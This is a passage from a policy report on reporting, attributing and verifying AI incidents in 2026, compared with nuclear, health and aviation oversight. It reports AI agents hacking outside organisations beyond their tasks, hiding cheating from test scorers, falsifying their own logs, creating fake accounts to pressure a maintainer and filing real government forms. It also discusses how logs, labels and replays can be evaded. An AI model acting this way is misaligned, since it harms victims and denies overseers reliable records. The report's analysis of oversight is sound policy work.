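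The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the duty's first purpose. A harm threshold fits poorly with that purpose, because reports required only after someone has suffered serious harm can warn of the next such event but not the first.

California's threshold is higher still. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), that exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The bigger obstacle to reporting is the amount of harm required. Loss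 of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a "catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

Deception of the developer is reportable even if no one is hurt, provided that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two weeks after the hearing, outside investigators reported that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records, which strengthens the argument that this provision applied. The Office of Emergency Services hasn't adopted that argument. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

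American federal agencies have a much broader definition. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published in October. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as any significant step that an agent takes without instructions and that undermines its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the developer. If an outsider manipulated the agent into doing it, the event belongs in another category. The practices also cover near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have qualified.

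These practices are voluntary, though. A White House task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and has assigned an official to design the process, but Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires disclosure. An American claim that "our developers must report incidents" is therefore true only for a few severe incidents in some states, and otherwise refers to a White House demand.

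China sets short reporting deadlines, but its rules have similar gaps. Its generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover a model still being tested in a laboratory. Its cybersecurity measures concern damage to networks and data. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a foreign company while the developer's own systems kept working, the developer might not have to report the incident under either set of measures.

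California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. SB 53 doesn't exclude deaths or damage abroad, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only domestic bodies with which California may share a report: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. None of the laws in the table requires a government that receives a report to warn the victim's government, so any warning depends on whatever alert channels exist between countries.

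Most deadlines also start when the developer discovers the incident. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so it could probably have met a 15-day deadline even though more than two months had passed since the tip. A developer that rarely searches its logs will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet.

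The date of discovery can be disputed. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, a day after making the connection. If discovery means the first sign that any employee saw, the announcement came about eight weeks after discovery.

### The 2026 cases compared

At the end of July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). It had disclosed a fourth intrusion by 9 September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

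Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says that no harm resulted.

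| Case | How it came to light | Which government heard, and from whom | Time taken | Who confirmed the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office and other authorities | OpenAI made the connection 9 days after its agents first ran code there | Hugging Face, OpenAI's security advisers and, for the agents' behaviour, METR |
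| Medicare portal | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI told Australia | About a month after discovery; public in September, three months after the breach | OpenAI and the Australian government |
| Anthropic's four cyber-test intrusions | Anthropic disclosed them | Anthropic gave the European Commission documents | Public between the end of July and 9 September | Mainly Anthropic |
| Visa applications | Anthropic disclosed them | Anthropic told the US government | Public in October, about five months after the first applications | The State Department, for the effect on its systems |
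| British institute's test | The institute was running the test | The tester was itself a government body | Public by September; full analysis in October | The institute, with a separate assessment by Anthropic |

In most of these cases the first detailed account came from the organisation whose system or test had caused the trouble. Victims could usually confirm what had happened on their own machines. The State Department, for instance, could say whether anyone had compromised its systems, but not why the model had left the practice form or how often other models had done something similar.

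Of these cases, the British one most directly required a government to account for itself. "No harm resulted" is a national safety claim that something did not happen. Other governments can check this claim more easily than most, because software projects of this kind generally keep public records of submitted code and because Anthropic published its own assessment. That assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had its own reputation to protect, but its interests weren't the same as the institute's.

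### Whose agent it was, and whether somebody sent it

Attributing an intrusion requires evidence from both the victim and the AI developer. The victim's logs show what the intruder did and when. Hugging Face, for example, could work out which systems and credentials the agents had touched, but not whether the agents ran on a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model. The developer's logs show which agent acted, which version of the model it used and what instructions it had. With a closed model, only the developer (and perhaps a customer) has these records, and the developer has commercial and legal reasons not to share them.

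The person running an open-weight model may be the only one with any records. Identifying the model then gives little indication of which country is responsible. After an American company's agents attacked it, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own computers, because the safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work.

Agent identifiers could speed up attribution. If a developer attached a signed label to everything its agents do online, a victim would know whom to contact. This would help when an agent goes wrong while working openly, for example by filling in the wrong government form. It would help less with agents that operate through other people's accounts, as some of OpenAI's did, and a state planning an attack would leave the label off. A missing label is therefore not evidence that an intrusion was deliberate.

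Even genuine logs can contain falsehoods. Three researchers examined OpenAI's records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents wanted to hide their cheating from the software that scored the test, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. A random sample of 20 transcripts would have about a 77 per cent chance of including at least one with falsified material. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, which an agent can't rewrite. An outside body could also hold daily hashes of the logs to guard against tampering by the developer.

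Investigators with a preserved copy of the model can repeat the event with one detail changed. Britain's institute replayed its July scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks didn't fall, which is evidence against the explanation that the model had only misunderstood whom it was attacking. Investigators can't run such a test if the developer has deleted or retrained the model. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had kept the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack, but had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a replay.

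Intent is the hardest part of attribution to establish. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion on purpose, people would probably call it dangerous cyber-espionage. The victim's logs might look identical whether the intrusion was deliberate or accidental. The operator holds most of the evidence that it was an accident: the instructions it gave, the agents' recorded reasoning, and what its staff did when they found out. OpenAI's agents were instructed to solve hacking exercises, and some reasoned that Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. The roughly 70,000 messages and files they exchanged would also have been difficult to fabricate afterwards.

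But this evidence can't completely rule out a deliberate operation. An intelligence service could give its AI agents a test that they were likely to solve by breaking into a chosen target, and their reasoning would then look the same as in an accidental break-in. To rule this out, investigators would have to examine what the operator's staff knew and intended.

METR's investigators had agreed not to do that. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, mostly studying the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions had been removed. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also acknowledges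 that it made some editing decisions partly because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

The investigation nevertheless changed what the public knew. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible. In July OpenAI had said its models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI may have believed its first account, which it labelled as preliminary. A government that had repeated that account abroad would have had to correct it five weeks later.

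### Proposals to make reports more reliable

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the think tank published in September 2026, argues that existing rules don't ensure that anyone reports, independently investigates or learns from incidents like these. It makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
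2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out "safe harbours", legal protections that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

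The second recommendation would have made the most difference in 2026. Every case in the table except the Medicare breach happened during a test, and the Medicare agent was doing a research task for OpenAI. The fifth recommendation is probably the least costly because storage is cheap, and nobody can investigate properly once the evidence is gone.

Requiring reports of near misses risks over-reporting. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. If each instance of cheating counted as a near miss, 10,000 agents that cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the British tests would generate about 1,260 reports, and the important ones could get lost. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that reporting mechanisms can be too broad to act on as well as too narrow for meaningful oversight. The federal definition offers a reasonable filter. It would count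 an agent that finds an open route to the internet, because that agent has come close to escaping control, but not one that copies a test answer within its own environment.

Independent investigations need money and, more importantly, skilled people. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Forty investigations on the same scale would use about $16 million in credits, which large developers could afford, but few organisations have staff who could do the work. This shortage is a good reason to limit investigations to serious cases, as GovAI proposes, but a weaker reason to have none.

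Secrecy is a more difficult objection, because a full report describes how safeguards failed and which weaknesses may remain unfixed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for this reason, among others, so its officials may know of incidents that foreign governments never hear about. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among developers to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, but found its implementation and use unclear. Regulators could ask for a detailed confidential report and a short one they can share. Other countries would learn from the short report which systems to check, but could not use it to confirm the developer's explanation.

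Developers may also fear that a candid report will become evidence against them. Hoefer notes that the information that helps prevent the next incident, such as when engineers learned of a problem, is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI's safe harbours could offer more protection, but a generous one would let a negligent company escape the consequences by confessing quickly. Protecting only the contents of a timely and truthful report would be safer, with courts free to use any evidence they obtain elsewhere.

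### The European Commission's investigations

A developer that invites investigators can decide what they see. The European Commission may soon test whether a government can obtain evidence without an invitation. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the EU's AI Office, but Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

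Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, although the decision could be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It reportedly wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU.

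Its powers are much stronger than METR's. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, and a lawyer quoted by The Next Web explains that refusing a request, giving misleading answers and blocking a model evaluation can each be punished separately. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give the Commission access to models and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Staffing may be a constraint, since Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

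The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Act could still apply if the incidents count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

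The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which in the Act means trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to run such a trial. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's first statement distinguished Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model". If Sol was already on the market, the exemption for unreleased models is hard to apply to it, even if it covers the internal model that did most of the damage.

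If the lawyers are right, the EU can demand more information about a chatbot on sale than about a stronger model that its developer keeps for research. A European government could then truthfully tell others that "our law requires developers to report serious AI incidents", even though the law would not cover the most common kind of incident in 2026. If the Commission's reading prevails, the EU could compel answers about failures inside an American laboratory. Other governments would still depend on how much of those answers the Commission chose to publish, because its rules also protect companies' confidential information.

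## How nuclear, health and aviation bodies check governments

Governments kept quiet about accidents and epidemics long before AI, and international bodies in nuclear safety, public health and aviation have spent decades dealing with the problem. These bodies have to find out about events that a government hasn't reported and judge, before anything goes wrong, whether its safety system works.

### How Sweden found out about Chernobyl

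A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on the night of 25–26 April 1986, and the Soviet government didn't warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, a monitor at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactivity on workers passing through it, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Staff then found contamination on the ground. The plant's managers couldn't identify the source and sent about 800 people away, Kyiv Post reports.

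Swedish scientists narrowed down the source within the day. Readings were high along the whole east coast, so Forsmark was an unlikely source. Early measurements by the defence research institute pointed to a reactor accident, not a bomb. Meteorologists calculated that the air had passed over Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine in the previous days. Suspicion first fell on the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, because it was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl.

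The Swedish embassy in Moscow told Soviet officials that a severe accident had probably happened. The officials denied it and did not confirm it when the embassy asked again that afternoon, according to Kyiv Post. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Time quotes from the brief television statement: "Measures are being taken to eliminate the consequences of the accident."

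The measurements refuted the denial, but they couldn't show whether the reactor was still burning or how much more radiation would escape. Sweden needed Soviet information to judge whether the accident was under control.

Sweden also needed equipment it had bought for another purpose. It had set up about 25 radiation stations at the end of the 1950s to track fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and its defence researchers were continuously filtering the air for radioactive particles. A country without such a network would probably have found out later.

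### What the notification convention requires

Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later, once thirty days had passed since the first three states agreed to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The agency receives the notifications and passes them on.

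The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that may be affected. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then promptly provide what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, its own measurements and its protective measures. It must send updates at intervals, including on when the emergency is likely to end. Each country must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

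But the state where the accident happens makes most of the judgements. It decides whether the release has crossed or may cross a border, and whether it "could be of radiological safety significance" for another country. It must notify "forthwith", but no limit in hours is set. It has to share only the information available to it, so a government that takes few measurements will have little to report. It can provide details in confidence, and it must answer an affected country's questions only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

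The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers any nuclear reactor, but its list of covered activities doesn't mention nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, states "may" notify others but don't have to. The convention gives the IAEA no right to inspect the site or contradict the notifying state. A country that feels misled can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other country has opted out of both.

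If the convention had existed in April 1986, the Soviet Union might have had more reason to report the accident. Staying silent would have broken the convention, but Sweden would still have needed its own instruments to discover the breach.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The amounts were tiny. The highest of about 400 results was 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, in Romania (*Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, from ASN, the French nuclear regulator). The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region about the cloud, and none reported an event that could have caused it, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020).

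*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiled 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of material deposited on the ground. The data pointed to a spent nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Russia's Mayak complex. The paper ruled out a crashed satellite and a release in Romania as the source.

The cloud also contained traces of ruthenium-103, which helped scientists estimate the fuel's age. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 has one of 372 days, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. It falls roughly 100,000-fold in two years and another 300-fold in the third. Masson and colleagues concluded that the plant had reprocessed the fuel no more than two years after it left a reactor, perhaps to make a radioactive source for a physics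 experiment in Italy.

This ratio also depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so a military origin remained possible. Hopp and colleagues therefore measured ruthenium's stable isotopes in an air filter from Vienna. Their proportions matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor and didn't match fuel from plutonium production for weapons.

Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, denied that any of its sites had had an incident. In World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, it argued that a release that large would have set off alarms, and said that an independent laboratory had checked 250 Mayak employees and found no excess exposure. In an earlier statement, *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content*, it noted that some of the highest readings came from Romania, about 3,000 kilometres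 from Mayak.

Outsiders could answer the Romanian argument with their own data. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* explains that Romania's stations record concentrations several times a day, while most others in Europe take weekly readings. If a cloud passes in one day, a weekly average shows only a seventh of its average level on that day. The Romanian readings also showed the plume moving westward, so it had come from further east. Four sites within 20 kilometres of Mayak had high concentrations in the last week of September.

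European regulators couldn't check what Rosatom said about alarms and employees. They asked their Russian counterpart about taking measurements on site and "did not receive a positive answer", according to ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*. A Russian-organised international commission met twice in 2018 but reached no joint conclusion about the source of the ruthenium. Mayak is the most likely source on the published evidence, but by 2020 no country had accepted responsibility.

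Even if Mayak was the source, Russia might not have had to report the release. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA said the levels were far below those requiring measures to protect the public. Russia could therefore have argued that the release had no safety significance for other countries. Instead it denied that there had been an incident, which gave other countries a reason to doubt its later reassurances.

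### When the WHO hears about an outbreak from someone else

The World Health Organization (WHO) can act on information that a government didn't send. Its powers come from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations*).

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The government must report the event if at least two of four criteria are met: its health effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza.

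Article 9 of the International Health Regulations allows the WHO to use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as news stories and messages from other countries. Before acting on a report, the WHO must consult that government and try to obtain verification. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, the WHO should tell other countries what it knows.

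In 2024, governments changed "may" to "should" in that last provision, but the amended regulations apply to only 182 of the 196 countries, and the United States is among those that rejected them.

The regulations use "verification" in an unusual sense. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces their definition of it as a state's provision of information "confirming the status of an event" on its own territory. A government therefore verifies rumours about itself, and the independent evidence comes earlier, from the outside report that forces it to respond.

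In an average month, the WHO scans 60,000 pieces of information for such reports, detects 1,000 relevant signals and identifies 35 new events, according to *IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023). In 2022, 66 per cent of replies to its verification requests arrived in 24 to 48 hours, so many governments probably missed the 24-hour deadline.

Governments also have an incentive to notify the WHO before someone else does. The WHO generally can't share a government's own notification with all other countries until certain conditions are met, such as the disease spreading internationally or the WHO declaring an emergency. This restriction doesn't apply to reports from unofficial sources.

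#### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about unusual pneumonia cases, and the notices leaked online. The next day ProMED, an open platform for news of outbreaks, posted a translated Chinese media report. WHO headquarters saw it and told its China office to request verification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). The Wuhan authorities published their first statement on their website the same day, and the China office found it there.

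The WHO had learned of the outbreak from public sources, and says it asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January. Eastern Mirror reports that it asked again on 2 January and received information on 3 January. The reply took about two days, although the regulations allow only one.

The information was less reliable than this quick exchange might suggest. On 12 January, the WHO said in *COVID-19* (2020) that it was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations" in Wuhan. The notice reported 41 cases, no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". On 21 January, the WHO said there was evidence that the virus was passing between people, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021).

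By then, researchers abroad had found a way to check the official case count. On 17 January, Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City, China*, which based its estimate on three infected travellers detected in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. If each infection took ten days to detect, an infected person had roughly a 1 in 576 chance of flying abroad in that time. Three exported cases therefore implied about 1,700 cases in Wuhan by 12 January. The uncertainty interval ran from 427 to 4,471, so even the low end was ten times the official figure.

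Neither the estimate nor the late reply proves that Chinese officials were lying. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report it. With a new virus and few tests, officials could have missed most cases without hiding any. The WHO couldn't settle the question itself because the regulations let it offer to send experts but not require China to accept them.

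### Who examines a country's safety system

Outside experts can also examine a country's safety system before there is an event to investigate. Health, aviation and nuclear bodies do this in different ways.

| Programme | Who assesses | What they score | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's Joint External Evaluation | Foreign and WHO experts, together with the host's officials | Health capacities, each from 1 to 5 | Usually the report and scores |
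| ICAO's safety oversight audits | Auditors trained by ICAO | Several hundred questions, combined into a percentage | The percentage and any unresolved serious concern |
| IAEA peer-review missions | Specialists from other countries | Nothing; they make recommendations and suggestions | The report, unless the host keeps it confidential |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other member governments | Nothing; they question each country's report | Many national reports, but not the debates |

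A Joint External Evaluation is voluntary. The host country first scores itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. Foreign experts then visit, discuss the evidence with local officials and agree on final scores from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The missions to Sri Lanka in 2023 and South Africa in 2024 each lasted five days. In that time, the experts can question officials and see some facilities, but they can't test a whole health system, so they depend heavily on the host's documents.

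The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, audits governments more strictly. Its auditors examine how a state regulates aviation, including its laws, how it licenses pilots and certifies airlines, and how it investigates accidents. They mark each question as satisfactory or not, which leaves less room for negotiation than a five-point scale. For instance, if a state allows an airline to fly without the required safety checks, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and post it publicly until the state corrects the problem.

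In 2015 ICAO published a safety concern about Thailand's certification of airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai carriers, and Thailand had to recertify its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. Countries have to recognise each other's aviation certificates only if those certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, so the bad audit result gave other governments grounds to keep aircraft out.

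The IAEA's peer reviews, which are separate from its safeguards inspections to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, have much less force. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report on their own nuclear plants and answer one another's questions at regular meetings. The convention's preamble reaffirms that the state with jurisdiction over a nuclear installation is responsible for its safety (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). A country can also invite an IAEA team to examine a power station or the national regulator.

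International review teams can find real problems but cannot make a government fix them. In 2007 an IAEA team advised Japan to clarify how two national bodies divided responsibility for nuclear safety. Japan replaced both with a single regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Earlier reform might not have prevented the accident.

### Self-assessment compared with outside assessment

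Countries also report on their own health capacities to the WHO every year, so researchers can compare these scores with those that outsiders helped to set. Tsai and Turbat (2020) did this in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations for IHR core capacity?* for the 74 countries that had external scores at the time. After converting the self-assessments to the external evaluations' five-point scale, they found that the external scores were 1 to 1.5 points lower.

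Countries with high human development had about 3.2 times the odds of a large gap between their self-assessment and the external evaluation. Tsai and Turbat attribute this mainly to differences in how those countries interpreted the evaluation, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a government exaggerated to look good. But they also concluded that countries with weak civil liberties tended to overrate themselves. The two questionnaires weren't identical, and countries volunteered for the external evaluation, so the average gap may be different elsewhere.

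When a country rates its own capacity 4 out of 5, a foreign ministry should expect outsiders to give a lower score, even if nobody lied. But the ministry can't simply subtract a fixed amount from every country's rating, because the gap varies.

### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes

External scores are more valuable if they predict what happens in an emergency. Haider and colleagues (2020) tested two of them in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome*. The Global Health Security Index, a ranking that researchers compile from public information, agreed closely with the Joint External Evaluation (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Researchers working from documents therefore reached much the same view as visiting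 teams.

Neither score predicted deaths well. The external evaluation's correlation with deaths per million by 1 July 2020 was 0.37, so it accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation between countries. Unexpectedly, countries that had scored higher tended to report more deaths. After adjusting for other factors, including the share of people over 65, Haider and colleagues found no clear relationship. Each extra point on the evaluation was associated with 1 per cent fewer deaths, with an uncertainty range from 4 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more.

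A later analysis in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It also found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

Well-prepared countries may also have counted their deaths better, which would make them look worse. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma et al., 2023) tried to correct for this by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusting for age. It found lower mortality in countries with higher scores on the index, but the result didn't hold with two other sets of excess-death estimates, from the WHO and *The Economist*.

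These studies compare whole countries in a single pandemic, so they don't show that laboratories and surveillance are useless. A government can have excellent laboratories and still ignore their findings. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in 2019, yet the country went on to have one of the highest death rates among rich countries. Anyone judging a national safety claim can treat a high score as reasonable evidence that a capacity exists, but it is poor evidence that leaders will use that capacity in an emergency.

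### Declarations without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Members have agreed to make annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. A small support unit in Geneva collects these declarations, but nobody has a mandate to check them, and in a typical year only around half of the members submit them.

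The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union later submitted the convention's annual declarations, which began in 1987, without revealing the programme.

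Outsiders eventually disproved the story about the meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues visited the city and mapped where victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory and that livestock had died further along the same line. Sweden used similar reasoning in 1986, but it had its evidence within a day, while Meselson and colleagues published theirs 15 years after the outbreak. The spores hadn't reached another country's instruments, so foreign investigators had to wait until Russia let them in.

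Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching cheats. This objection reflects the trade-off between transparency and security. Biological inspections are also difficult because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines as for weapons, so inspectors might see everything in a building and still disagree about its purpose.

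A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and its proposal for an investigation received only two of the fifteen votes. Even if the Council had approved it, the convention would have had no standing team of inspectors to send.

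### What would work for AI

Sweden could tell that a Soviet denial was false because radioactive particles reached Swedish territory. Some AI failures also leave evidence abroad. When an agent breaks into a foreign company, the victim's servers may record its actions, as Hugging Face's did. But an agent that escapes from its test environment and stays on the developer's machines leaves no evidence abroad. For example, only insiders at OpenAI could see the message board that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

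Traces of an intrusion are also harder to interpret than fallout. The proportions of ruthenium isotopes depend on the reactor and fuel that produced them, and Russia couldn't change those proportions after the cloud had left. An intruder, however, can delete or fake records on the victim's computer and route its traffic through a third country.

Governments could still build the AI equivalent of Sweden's radiation stations by running decoy servers and comparing what the servers record. Decoys have no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspicious. If several countries saw the same unusual behaviour within hours, they would know that something was spreading even if no government admitted it. The comparison wouldn't reliably identify who was responsible, and it would miss an agent that attacked only a few chosen targets.

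They would need to set this up in advance. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules made after a crisis work best when they draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. For example, after Chernobyl, governments agreed on a notification convention in five months, partly because the IAEA already existed.

The WHO's procedure for unofficial reports would be the easiest part to copy. An AI body could accept reports from victims, researchers and journalists, give the government concerned 24 hours to respond, and warn others if it refused to cooperate. This would suit AI well, because outsiders exposed several of the 2026 incidents before the developers did. But a government might reply on time and still have nothing useful to say, because private companies control most of the relevant data on AI failures, as Wilkinson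 and colleagues point out. The procedure would therefore work only if national law let officials obtain a developer's logs quickly enough to meet the deadline.

Aviation's way of dividing accident investigations among countries could also suit AI. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can send representatives. Under a similar rule, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, with American participation. But the country leading a crash investigation usually controls the flight recorders because they are in the wreckage, while the nearest equivalent after an AI incident is on the developer's servers in another country.

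Outside audits of national AI regulators may be more realistic than inspections of models. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements. An audit like ICAO's wouldn't need access to the weights. Auditors could check whether a regulator has the legal power to stop a model, enough technical staff, and someone who answers incident reports at night. Other governments could then respond to the findings, for instance by restricting the use of models from countries with serious unresolved faults. Such restrictions would be harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft, because people can download an open-weight model from anywhere.

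The COVID-19 results are a reason not to rely on documents alone in such an audit. Auditors could also send an unannounced, simulated report of an escaped AI agent and time how long the regulator takes to reach the developer, obtain the logs and warn another country. The drill would expose a regulator that nobody could reach or that couldn't get the evidence, but it couldn't show how ministers would behave if the report were real and embarrassing.

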